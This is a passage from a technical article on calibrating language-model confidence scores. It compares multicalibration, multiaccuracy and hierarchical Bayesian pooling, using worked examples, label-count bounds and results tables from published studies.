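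1. Compute Δ for every combination of group and score, using the labelled answers.
2. Stop if every group meets the definition.
3. Otherwise, find the combination with the largest value of wΔ², where w is its share of all answers. Add Δ to the scores of those answers and round them to the grid.

Ignoring rounding, every such patch lowers the Brier score on the labelled answers. For an answer with outcome Y and score f, the patch changes the squared error from (Y − f)² to (Y − f − Δ)², a reduction of 2Δ(Y − f) − Δ². The average of Y − f over the patched answers is Δ, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². If the patch covers a fraction w of the labelled answers, it lowers the overall Brier score by wΔ².

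This also limits the number of rounds. If a group violates the definition, its values of wΔ² add up to more than α. The grid has only about 1/α scores, so the largest value is at least about α². Rounding can undo part of the improvement, but because the Brier score can't fall below 0, the full proof shows that the algorithm stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds, however many groups there are. This limit is 400 rounds for α = 0.1 and 40,000 for α = 0.01.

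Scoring a new answer requires a record of the patches. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores them as a list in its experiments and applies them to new cases one at a time, in the original order. The order matters because an earlier patch can change whether a later one applies.

The proof covers only the labelled answers. Each patch depends on the results of earlier ones, so an algorithm that repeatedly reuses the same labels can fit their chance variation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed a version that limits this overfitting. For each set of answers, the algorithm starts with a guess of the accuracy and receives a deliberately noisy measurement only if the guess is clearly wrong.

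### An example with overlapping groups

Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.8, and its questions fall equally into four cells: medical calculations, other medical questions, other calculations and everything else. The list of groups contains "medicine", "calculation" and "everything". The model is right 80% of the time overall, so its scores are marginally calibrated, but it is right on only 75% of medical questions and 70% of calculations. With a small enough tolerance, the algorithm makes four patches:

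| Questions | Share correct | Start | Patch 1: calculation at 0.8 | Patch 2: everything at 0.8 | Patch 3: medicine at 0.7 | Patch 4: calculation at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Other medical | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other calculation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The rest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
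| Brier score | | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.1475 | 0.145 |

The algorithm patches calculation first because half of all answers are calculations and their scores are on average 0.1 too high, which gives wΔ² = 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. For medicine, the figure is only 0.00125. The first patch lowers the score for other calculations from the correct 0.8 to 0.7, and the fourth patch restores it. After that patch, every score equals the true rate, and the Brier score has fallen by 0.015.

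The algorithm makes all four patches only if the tolerance is below 0.0025. At 0.002, it needs four rounds, although the theoretical limit is a million. At 0.01, which may sound strict, it stops without changing any score.

Medical calculations were not on the list, but the algorithm still found their true rate because the first two patches gave calculations a different score from everything else. This won't always happen. Suppose the shares correct in the four cells were 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Medical questions, calculations and the full set of questions would each average 0.8, so a score of 0.8 would be perfectly multicalibrated but wrong by 0.1 in every cell. Only adding "medical calculation" to the list would reveal the error.

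### Tolerance in rare subjects

The squared-error definition divides α by the group's share of all answers, so it allows much larger errors in rare subjects. In the running example, 400 of the 820 answers are in mathematics and 20 are in maritime law. At α = 0.01, the allowed root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 820/400) = 0.14 in mathematics and √(0.01 × 820/20) = 0.64 in maritime law. A model could give every maritime law answer a confidence of 0.9, get 30% of them right and still satisfy the definition.

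The actual scores are all 0.9, but the model is right on 60% of maritime law answers. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy, times the group's share of all answers, is 0.3² × 20/820 = 0.0022. The figure is 0.0012 each for history and mathematics. All three figures are well below 0.01, so at α = 0.01 the algorithm leaves every score at 0.9. At α = 0.002 it lowers maritime law to 0.60 and leaves the other two alone, and at α = 0.001 it corrects all three.

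Other definitions treat small groups differently. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe three ways in which the permitted error can depend on a group's share P. If all answers in a group have the same score, these work out as follows:

| Largest permitted gap between score and accuracy | Gap permitted in maritime law, relative to mathematics |
|---|---|
| α | the same |
| α/√P | 4.5 times as large |
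| α/P | 20 times as large |

The squared-error form also permits a gap 4.5 times as large in maritime law. This matches the ratio of the standard errors. If the true accuracy is 0.9, the standard error of the share correct is 0.015 with 400 labels and 0.067 with 20. A rule that scales this way applies the same standard of evidence to both subjects but does not guarantee the same accuracy. The measure that Tax and colleagues use scales this way because it divides each group's error by the variation expected from chance. By this measure, the raw score of 0.9 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the truth in maritime law and 3.3 in history and mathematics.

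The first rule, which is closest to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original definition, would serve a shipping lawyer better. Tightening the squared-error form has a similar effect, but limiting the root-mean-square error in maritime law to 0.05 would take an α of about 0.00006, which would put the limit on the number of rounds at about a billion. In practice the algorithm would stop much sooner. A strict tolerance can't make up for missing labels, though. The algorithm would set the maritime law score to the observed 0.60, whereas partial pooling gave 0.75.

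A minimum group size is a common safeguard. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) used only groups with more than 0.5% of the data, because the known algorithms tend to overfit smaller ones. Maritime law, with 2.4% of the answers, would meet this threshold. But the paper's smallest dataset had about 10,000 examples, so even the smallest permitted group had about 50.

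### Multiaccuracy and calibrated multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy requires only that each group's average score equals its average accuracy. The simplest way to achieve it is a regression that adds a constant to an answer's score for each group the answer belongs to. The regression chooses the constants that minimise the Brier score. At that minimum, every group's average error is zero, because otherwise shifting the group's scores to remove the error would lower the Brier score further.

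In the four-cell example, the regression gives a score of 0.95 to questions that are neither medical nor calculations, and subtracts 0.1 for medicine and 0.2 for calculation:

| Questions | Share correct | Regression score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Other medical | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Other calculation | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| The rest | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

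Every cell is off by 0.05, but the errors cancel within each group. The Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.1475, which is five-sixths of the improvement from full multicalibration. The regression fits only one number per group, so it is less likely to fit noise. A logistic version works on log-odds, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. This version is the crossed-effects model from the previous section without partial pooling.

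Calibrated multiaccuracy also requires the scores to be calibrated over all answers together. In the example, this changes 0.65 to 0.6, 0.75 to 0.8, and both 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.9, which makes every score correct. It works here because the regression gave each cell a different score. In general, recalibrating the scores can disturb the group averages, so the two corrections may have to alternate.

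Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that requiring multiaccurate scores to be calibrated overall is practical and valuable. Standard regression and calibration software can meet both requirements with about the same resources as multiaccuracy alone. They prove that multiaccurate scores can be nearly useless for decisions without overall calibration. In one construction, a simple rule predicts the outcome correctly 75% of the time, yet no decision based on the multiaccurate score does better than a coin toss. If the score is also calibrated overall, predicting "correct" whenever it exceeds 0.5 is at least as accurate as the best rule in the collection used to define multiaccuracy.

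That result applies to a threshold of 0.5, which suits decisions where both kinds of mistake cost the same. A missed error usually costs more than an unnecessary check, so a review threshold will often be higher. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, note that calibrated multiaccuracy supports a narrower range of decisions than full multicalibration. The following example shows what can go wrong. Suppose history and mathematics have equally many answers, and half the answers in each subject score 0.7 and half score 0.9:

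| Score | Share correct in history | Share correct in mathematics | Share correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The scores are calibrated overall, and the average score and average accuracy are both 0.8 in each subject, so calibrated multiaccuracy holds. But a review threshold of 0.85 would be useless for history questions, because the answers that pass are no more accurate than those sent to a person. A test for multicalibration would detect this because it compares each score with the accuracy at that score within each subject.

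### Tests on question answering

Detommaso and colleagues were early to apply multicalibration to language models, and they found that the basic algorithm overfits when a combination of group and score contains few labelled answers. They made three changes:

- Each patch covers all of a group's answers with scores up to some value, or from some value upwards, so it rests on more labels. If no such range has any average error, no single score does either, under a mild continuity condition.
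- The patch fits a logistic curve with two parameters instead of adding a constant, because the answers it covers now have different scores.
- The algorithm sets some labels aside and stops when the Brier score on them no longer falls, or when the next patch would cover too few answers.

They tested the methods on six sets of questions with four models that are now old, including Mistral 7B. The starting score was P(True), and the groups were clusters of similar questions. The average Brier scores were:

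| Method | MMLU | BigBench | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.305 | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| Binning without groups | 0.230 | 0.244 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Logistic curve without groups | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Basic patching | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Improved patching | 0.225 | 0.242 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
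| Regression with group terms | 0.224 | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.198 |

Most of the improvement came from recalibration that ignored groups. On MMLU, a single logistic curve achieved 97% of improved patching's reduction. Improved patching did not beat the better of the two ungrouped methods by more than 0.0034 on any dataset. The regression, which guarantees only multiaccuracy, did about as well as improved patching.

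Basic patching was worse than both ungrouped methods on all six datasets. Detommaso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A loose tolerance may also have contributed by stopping the algorithm while large errors remained, as it would in the four-cell example at α = 0.01.

The overall Brier score could hide a benefit to individual subjects, so they also measured calibration within 16 MMLU topics, this time using groups based on a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Improved patching had a lower squared calibration error than the single logistic curve in all 16, but usually by little. Taking square roots gives the typical errors:

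| Topic | Raw scores | Logistic curve without groups | Improved patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Security | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

In religion, binning without groups did much better than either, with a typical error of 0.18, and it also beat improved patching in three other topics. Chance inflates the errors in topics with few questions, which may explain some of these reversals. Improved patching consistently beats a single logistic curve across topics, but in most of them the difference is too small to change which answers people should check.

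### Claims in long biographies

Groups made a bigger difference in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024). Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote biographies of 8,541 people. Another model split the biographies into claims and marked each true or false. Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping groups from facts about the people, such as their sex, and from pairs of such facts. They fitted the corrections on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest.

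One of their starting scores was a form of stated confidence. The model rated each claim from 1 to 5, and the score weighted these ratings by the probability the model gave to each. The results were:

| Method | Llama: Brier score overall | Llama: worst group's Brier score | Llama: worst typical calibration error | Mistral: Brier score overall | Mistral: worst group's Brier score | Mistral: worst typical calibration error |
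|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.177 | 0.270 | 0.26 | 0.397 | 0.427 | 0.58 |
| Logistic curve without groups | 0.161 | 0.311 | 0.26 | 0.175 | 0.318 | 0.27 |
| Basic patching | 0.152 | 0.253 | 0.11 | 0.164 | 0.259 | 0.12 |
| Regression with group terms | 0.150 | 0.248 | 0.09 | 0.161 | 0.249 | 0.08 |

For Llama, ordinary recalibration lowered the overall Brier score but left the worst-group calibration error unchanged. It also raised the highest Brier score in any group from 0.270 to 0.311. Adding group terms cut the worst-group calibration error by about two-thirds. The pattern was similar when the starting score was P(True) or agreement between repeated answers. The regression with group terms had the lowest worst-group calibration error in all six combinations of model and score, although it does not guarantee calibration at each score within a group.

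In Liu and Wu's tests, unlike Detommaso and colleagues', basic patching beat ordinary recalibration. Having more labels probably helped, since each of the thousands of biographies contains several claims. Liu and Wu also found the usual stopping rule too conservative, so they instead kept patching until results on the calibration data stopped improving.

This evidence is weaker because the marking model may make more mistakes about some groups of people than others, and because claims within a biography tend to be right or wrong together.

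### Ordinary recalibration as a rival

Hansen and colleagues studied how often multicalibration is worth the effort. They ran two families of multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets about people, two text datasets and two image datasets. The tasks were classification problems, such as predicting income or detecting toxic comments, and did not involve judging a language model's answers. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured calibration error in the group where it was highest.

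On four of the five tabular datasets, multicalibration gave simple neural networks little or no benefit, because ordinary training had already made them well calibrated in most groups. It helped more with models that start out badly calibrated. For these models, isotonic regression often did nearly as well. It fits a single rising step function to all the scores without using group membership, and it has no settings to tune.

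The gains were larger on text and images, where basic patching reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. The comparison with isotonic regression was mixed:

| Task | Raw scores | Isotonic regression | Basic patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (DistilBERT) | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews (ResNet-56) | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On product reviews, the error shrank but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%, partly because the base model had less data to train on. Users of a commercial language model don't face this trade-off, since they cannot retrain the model. The relevant comparison for them is between multicalibration and ordinary recalibration on the same labels.

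Hansen and colleagues also found both families very sensitive to their settings. Across 30 experiments on tabular data, the newer family needed at least 15 configurations to perform at its best, and searching through them took one to two hours for 100,000 examples. They recommend trying ordinary recalibration first and checking the error in the worst group. This advice makes sense for language models too, though with many subjects and few examples in each, the worst measured error will partly reflect chance.

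### Multicalibration at Meta

Tax and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report the largest known deployment of multicalibration. Their method, MCGrad, takes a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for groups itself. They designed it this way because engineers struggled to say which groups mattered. For language model answers, the features could be the subject, language and format of the question.

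MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors remaining after the previous ones. The current confidence score is one of the features, so a tree can pick out "law questions with scores above 0.85" and correct them together. The correction changes the scores and may create errors at the new values, so MCGrad runs another round with the new scores as a feature. It stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores.

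This avoids rounding the scores after every patch, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain when it works. If the trees can only add a correction for each group, the result is multiaccurate. If they can also limit corrections to a range of scores, the result is multicalibrated after rounding once at the end. This guarantee covers every group, whereas an earlier analysis of MCGrad guaranteed only a good average over groups. However, trees that can make finer corrections also need more labels to avoid overfitting.

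On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced Tax and colleagues' measure of multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for basic patching. That test covered a very large number of groups, none specified in advance. On a short list of specified groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and basic patching by 36%. MCGrad's gains ranged from 3% on the smallest dataset, with 11,079 examples, to 93% on one with 3.2 million. Size is not the only reason for the 3% gain, because the smallest dataset showed little miscalibration to begin with.

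In live tests on 27 of Meta's models, MCGrad significantly outperformed a single logistic curve on 24. Tax and colleagues could calculate Brier scores for three of these, and MCGrad reduced them by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%. On another platform, it reduced ECE for 86% of 120 models. In a later sample of 65 models, it again reduced ECE for 86%, but raised it by at least 26% for about a tenth. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the failures and mostly found setup mistakes, such as training and test data from different populations.

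Tax and colleagues argue that these results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The two studies used different algorithms and error measures, and Tax and colleagues' datasets were up to 16 times as large, so both findings may be right in their own settings. Neither study tested confidence in a language model's answers, and Tax and colleagues list text among the uses they did not explore.

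MCGrad's default settings would also prevent it from correcting maritime law separately. Each leaf of a tree, a set of answers that receive the same correction, needs at least 160 labelled examples, and the sum of f(1 − f) over those examples, where f is the score, must reach 20. At a score of 0.9, each answer contributes 0.09, so a leaf needs 223 answers. History and mathematics have 400 answers each, which is enough, but maritime law has only 20, so its correction would come mostly from answers in other subjects. Much like partial pooling, this protects the score from the noise in 20 labels, but MCGrad doesn't explicitly estimate how much subjects differ.

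## Choosing between the methods with the labels available

History and mathematics have 400 labelled answers each, so each subject gets almost the same score from partial pooling as from multicalibration. Maritime law has 20, and there multicalibration with a strict tolerance gives the observed share correct, 0.60, while pooling gives 0.75. The table shows how this gap shrinks as people label more maritime law answers, and compares the typical error of the observed share with that of the pooled score under the Beta(18, 2) prior.

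| Labelled answers | Own share, if true accuracy is 0.60 | Pooled score, if true accuracy is 0.60 | Own share, if true accuracy is 0.85 | Pooled score, if true accuracy is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.065 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

With 20 labels, which method is better depends on the model's accuracy in the subject, which is still unknown. With 400, the two methods differ by at most 0.003, so collecting a few hundred labels in an important subject makes the choice nearly irrelevant there. These figures assume the model always states the same confidence. If it used five values equally often, 400 labels would provide only 80 per value.

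### What each method promises

| | Hierarchical Bayesian recalibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Intervals contain the true accuracy at the stated rate, on average over subjects | In each listed group, the share correct at each score is close to that score |
| Groups | All subjects together, with no promise for any particular one | Every listed group, including overlapping ones |
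| Assumptions | The common distribution and the shape of the curve are right | None about how groups resemble each other |
| Labels | A handful per subject, or even none | Hundreds for each combination of group and score |
| What the user receives | A score with an interval for that subject | A score with an error bound that covers all listed groups |
| Usual failure | An unusual subject gets a score too close to the average | A small group gets a score that reflects chance |

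Both methods also assume that labelled and later answers come from the same source.

The methods give quite different results for maritime law from the same 20 answers. The hierarchical model gives a score of 0.75 and an interval from 0.61 to 0.87, which depends on Beta(18, 2) describing the subjects well. A distribution-free interval runs from 0.32 to 0.84, if we use exact binomial probabilities and require all three subjects' intervals to be right at once with 95% probability. It assumes nothing about how subjects are related, but it covers about half the scale. With a review threshold of 0.7, a person would check the maritime law answers if their score is 0.60 but not if it is 0.75.

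### Labels for each bin

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, prove a bound that turns a target error into a number of labels. They divide answers into groups that do not overlap, sort each group's answers by score and cut them into bins of at least b answers. The new score for a bin is its share correct. With probability at least 1 − α, every new score in every group is then within ε of the true accuracy, where

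ε = √(log(2N/(bα)) / (2(b − 1))) + ν

Here N is the total number of labelled answers, and ν allows for errors in the labels, so it is 0 if every label is correct. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the accuracy in a sample is likely to be from the true accuracy. There can be at most N/b bins, and the formula divides the permitted failure probability α among them.

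For an error of at most 0.1, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 labels per bin when N is 1,000, 400 when it is 5,000 and 500 when it is 20,000. The 57 subjects of MMLU with ten bins each make 570 bins, so 300 to 500 labels per bin would come to between 171,000 and 285,000 in total. That is far beyond the range of their advice, and at this size the formula asks for slightly more. With α = 0.05, it gives:

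| Bins per subject | Labels per bin | Total for 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 443 | 76,000 |
| 10 | 503 | 287,000 |

The number of bins matters much more than the slow growth in labels per bin. Models mostly state a few confidence values, so ten bins per subject would often be wasteful.

These counts are sufficient but not necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an accuracy of 0.5. The guarantee is also strict, since it covers all bins at once. If each bin only has to be within 0.1 with 95% probability, about 96 labels per bin are enough, or 55,000 for 570 bins. Up to 28 of the bins could then be off by more than 0.1, with no way to tell which ones.

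Pooling needs far fewer labels. With 20 labels for each of 57 subjects, or 1,140 in total, the typical error of a single score per subject is 0.046 if accuracies follow Beta(18, 2). The distribution-free guarantee for these scores requires 22,000 labels, but it also covers subjects that don't fit the common distribution.

The sampling method also affects how many questions are needed. If 20 in every 820 questions concern maritime law, collecting 388 maritime law questions by random sampling takes about 16,000 questions in total. Sampling by subject avoids this.

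A model judge can't easily make up for a shortage of labels. With the example judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the measured accuracy in history would be 0.87 instead of 0.95, so ν would have to be at least 0.08. A target of 0.1 would then leave only 0.02 for sampling error, which takes 25 times as many labels per bin as allowing the full 0.1. Correcting the judge's marks first would allow a smaller ν, but the correction has its own uncertainty.

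### The number and size of groups

The bound above is for groups that do not overlap. For overlapping groups, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves how the number of labels must grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. The error is the largest value, across groups, of a group's ECE multiplied by its share of all answers. Up to logarithmic factors, ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² labels and multicalibration about 1/ε³. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labels for ordinary calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. These rates leave out constants, so they don't give actual label counts.

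Ordinary calibration needs fewer labels than multicalibration because it can be met by giving every answer the same score, equal to the overall accuracy. Multicalibration can require many different scores, depending on the groups. With K scores and T labels, rounding adds an error of about 1/K, and chance adds about √(K/T) because each score has only T/K labels. The total is lowest when K is about the cube root of T. That means 10 scores and two errors of about 0.1 each with 1,000 labels, or 20 scores and two errors of about 0.05 each with 8,000.

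The matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Its proof constructs about 1/ε kinds of question with slightly different accuracies, and a small collection of groups that forces the scores to distinguish them. Estimating each kind's accuracy closely enough takes about 1/ε² labels, or about 1/ε³ in total.

The number of groups has little effect because the upper bound depends only on its logarithm, which triples when the number of groups goes from 10 to 1,000. When there are only a few groups, estimating the accuracy for every possible combination of memberships may take fewer labels. G groups form at most 2^G combinations, so this takes about 2^G/ε² labels. Medicine and calculation form only four combinations, but ten yes-or-no properties like those that Fedorova and colleagues used could form 1,024.

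The size of the groups matters much more. The paper's measure multiplies each group's error by the group's share, so a gap of 0.05 in maritime law adds only 0.0012. Getting the gap down to 0.05 through the general guarantee would require setting ε to 0.0012, which makes 1/ε³ about 550 million. Labelling a few hundred maritime law answers and correcting that subject directly would do about the same.

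*Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) gives the effect of size without this weighting. The number of labels needed to bring the measured gap within ε of the true gap, for every large enough combination of group and score, is proportional to 1/(ε²γψ). Here γ is the smallest group's share of all answers, and ψ is the smallest share of a group's answers that a score may have. For ε = 0.1, a group the size of maritime law and scores that each cover a tenth of it, this is about 41,000 labels, before a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and candidate corrections. Sampling by subject removes γ and leaves about 1,000 for that subject. The result is about measuring errors reliably and does not imply that any of the candidate corrections is good.

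The algorithm that achieves the 1/ε³ rate produces randomised scores, which are awkward for reviewers. It is not known whether fixed scores can match that rate in general. The best guarantee for fixed scores that *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* lists is 1/ε⁷, for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm. These are worst-case guarantees, and fixed scores may do much better on real questions.

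The rate also depends on what people want to predict. An answer that is either correct or incorrect has only one unknown, its probability of being correct. Someone who grades answers on a scale may want to predict both the average grade and the typical deviation from it. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rate then rises to 1/ε⁴, and to 1/ε⁵ for the average, variance and skewness together.

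### Conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy, which only requires the average score in each group to match the group's accuracy, needs fewer labels than multicalibration. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* that it takes about 1/ε² labels and that ordinary regression software can achieve it. They also define a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The first of these also requires the errors within each group to be uncorrelated with the score. They prove that this prevents a kind of overconfidence that multiaccuracy permits, in which scores within a group vary more than the true probabilities do.

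This condition detects the problem in the earlier example with scores of 0.7 and 0.9. History answers were right 80% of the time at both scores, so the average score matched the average accuracy, but the score minus the accuracy rose from −0.1 to 0.1. In mathematics, where the accuracies were 60% and 100%, this difference fell from 0.1 to −0.1.

A separate slope for each subject corrects both. History gets a slope of zero, so all its answers score 0.8, while mathematics gets a slope of 2, which spreads its scores to 0.6 and 1.0. The hierarchical model also has a slope for each subject, but pulls the slopes towards their average. If the subjects do not overlap and a smooth curve fits, it therefore already provides much of what multicalibration adds to multiaccuracy.

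### The closest direct comparisons

No published study appears to compare a hierarchical Bayesian model with multicalibration on language model confidence. The nearest test is by Detommaso and colleagues, who compared multicalibration with a logistic regression that adds a constant for each group, without pooling. The group constants hardly helped across the 16 MMLU topics, where the regression's squared calibration error was always within 0.0004 of that of a single curve for all answers. Improved patching therefore beat both by nearly the same margins, which were usually small. In Liu and Wu's biographies, however, a regression with group terms had the lowest worst-group error of any method. The better method evidently depends on the groups and the data, and neither study included pooling or separate slopes for each group.

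*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) compares a Bayesian classifier with PMCBoost, a multicalibration method, on three datasets about people. The classifier computes a posterior for every subgroup and makes only predictions that are statistically consistent with it. It was competitive with PMCBoost on a measure of multicalibration, although it was not designed for that purpose. It was also more accurate than the other methods on the subgroups for which it made predictions, but this comparison favors it because it could skip difficult subgroups.

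Their results don't transfer directly to confidence scores, because the classifier predicts yes or no. If 50 of 100 identical people have some attribute, the classifier makes no prediction, since either label would be wrong for half of them, but a confidence score of 0.5 would be exactly right.

### A hierarchical model followed by binning

Manggala and colleagues combine the two approaches for language models. They call their condition QA-calibration. A fixed rule assigns each question and answer pair to one cell, and among the answers in a cell with score p, a share p must be correct. Binning each cell separately achieves this with enough labels but is noisy in small cells. Their second method therefore adds a hierarchical model:

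1. Split the labelled answers into two halves.
2. Fit a hierarchical logistic regression to the first half, with a partially pooled intercept and slope for each cell.
3. Use the regression to give each answer in the second half a fitted probability of being correct.
4. Sort the second half into bins within each cell, and use the average fitted probability in each bin as the new score.

The regression is the hierarchical model described earlier, but uses the raw score instead of its log-odds. The last step does not use the marks in the second half, so a cell's own marked answers affect its new scores only through the regression.

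They tested the method on five sets of questions with Mistral and Gemma, two small models that are now old. The models stated their confidence as a number or in words such as "likely". To form the cells, an algorithm split the embeddings of question and answer pairs repeatedly, along one dimension at a time. Llama 3.1 marked the answers by comparing them with reference answers. On MMLU, the average gap between score and accuracy within cells was:

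| Method | Mistral, numbers | Gemma, numbers | Mistral, words | Gemma, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.639 | 0.636 | 0.532 | 0.603 |
| One logistic curve | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| Binning alone | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Full pooling, then binning | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.181 |
| Partial pooling, then binning | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.182 |

With numeric confidence, adding the hierarchical model to binning reduced the error by about a quarter. Full pooling, which fits the same curve to every cell, did almost as well, so most of that reduction did not come from differences between cells. Partial pooling improved on full pooling by about 0.01 for numeric confidence and made almost no difference for confidence expressed in words.

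It is also unclear why full pooling followed by binning did so much better than one logistic curve. Both methods fit probabilities from the raw score alone, so neither can account for some cells being more accurate than others. The gap may come from the binning itself, the tuning or the way the error was measured. The absolute errors are uncertain too, because the test set had only about 1,400 answers. If its bins held 20 answers each, a perfectly calibrated score would still show an error of up to about 0.09 by chance.

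The researchers also calculated the accuracy of the answers that pass a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. For Mistral with numeric confidence, this was 0.306 for the hybrid, 0.255 for raw confidence and 0.126 for one logistic curve. The last figure is so low because the curve reduces overconfident scores, so few answers pass the higher thresholds. A rising curve keeps answers in the same order, so a user who chose the threshold after recalibration would lose no accuracy compared with raw confidence.

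### What the hybrid guarantees

The bound above also holds for the hybrid, but ν then measures how far the regression's fitted probabilities are from the true accuracies. If ν is 0.05, keeping the total error within 0.1 leaves 0.05 for chance, which requires about four times as many answers per bin. If ν is 0.1, no number of answers is enough to guarantee that limit. The hybrid therefore has a weaker guarantee than binning alone, even though its measured error was lower in all four MMLU tests.

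Manggala and colleagues suggest estimating ν from held-out answers. They define ν by comparing averages at each score across all cells combined, but the bound holds in maritime law only if the misfit there is no larger than ν. Partial pooling makes this condition hard to meet in unusual subjects. If the true accuracy in maritime law is 0.60 and the regression gives 0.75, the misfit is 0.15. Measuring that misfit takes as many labelled maritime law answers as estimating the accuracy directly, so the hierarchical step cannot reduce the number of labels needed for a guarantee in that subject.

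The cells do not overlap, so the guarantee covers date questions as a group only if the rule for forming cells separates them from other questions. Cells formed from embeddings also may not match a subject that a lawyer would recognise, though the method can use any fixed rule, including one based on subjects. Manggala and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work and suggest adapting the patching algorithm of Detommaso and colleagues.

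### What an interaction term repairs

The crossed-effects model described earlier assumes that the effects of overlapping groups add up. They do not in the four-cell example, where medical questions are no harder than others unless they involve calculation. Fitting one term for medicine and one for calculation on the log-odds scale, without pooling, gives the additive scores below:

| Questions | Share correct | Additive score | With a pooled interaction | With a full interaction |
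|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Other medical | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Other calculation | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| The rest | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The additive scores have the right average for medicine and for calculation, but each cell is off by 0.03. Adding an interaction term that applies only to medical calculations removes these errors. The term is −0.98, so the odds of a correct answer on these questions are 0.37 times what the two separate effects would predict.

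With 100 labels in each cell, the standard error of this interaction term is 0.57, so its 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to 0.1 and includes zero. Detecting the interaction four times out of five would take about 270 labels per cell, or nearly 1,100 in total. A hierarchical model can use a less precise estimate by shrinking it towards zero. With 100 labels per cell and a Normal(0, 0.5) prior, the estimate shrinks to about −0.43, which gives the scores in the fourth column.

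In the earlier variant of this example, where every listed group averages 0.8 and multicalibration changes nothing, an additive model also fails to correct the confidence. Someone has to specify the combination of properties, as an interaction term in the hierarchical model or as a group in multicalibration. Ten properties form 45 pairs. A hierarchical model can include a term for every pair and shrink those with little data towards zero. Multicalibration can also list all 45 pairs as groups, but it has to ignore the small groups or risk fitting noise.

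### Using both methods in sequence

Running multicalibration on a hierarchical model's scores can undo the model's pooling if both steps use the same labels. In maritime law, for example, a strict multicalibration patch based on the same 20 answers moves the pooled score back to 0.60.

Fresh labels avoid this, but a full correction may still be too large. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, studied a similar problem with predictions of how people respond to a treatment. Subtracting each group's estimated bias removed the bias on average, but in finite samples it could leave errors more spread out between groups than before, because it overcorrected small or noisy groups. Their method instead reduces each correction according to how large the estimated bias is compared with its uncertainty.

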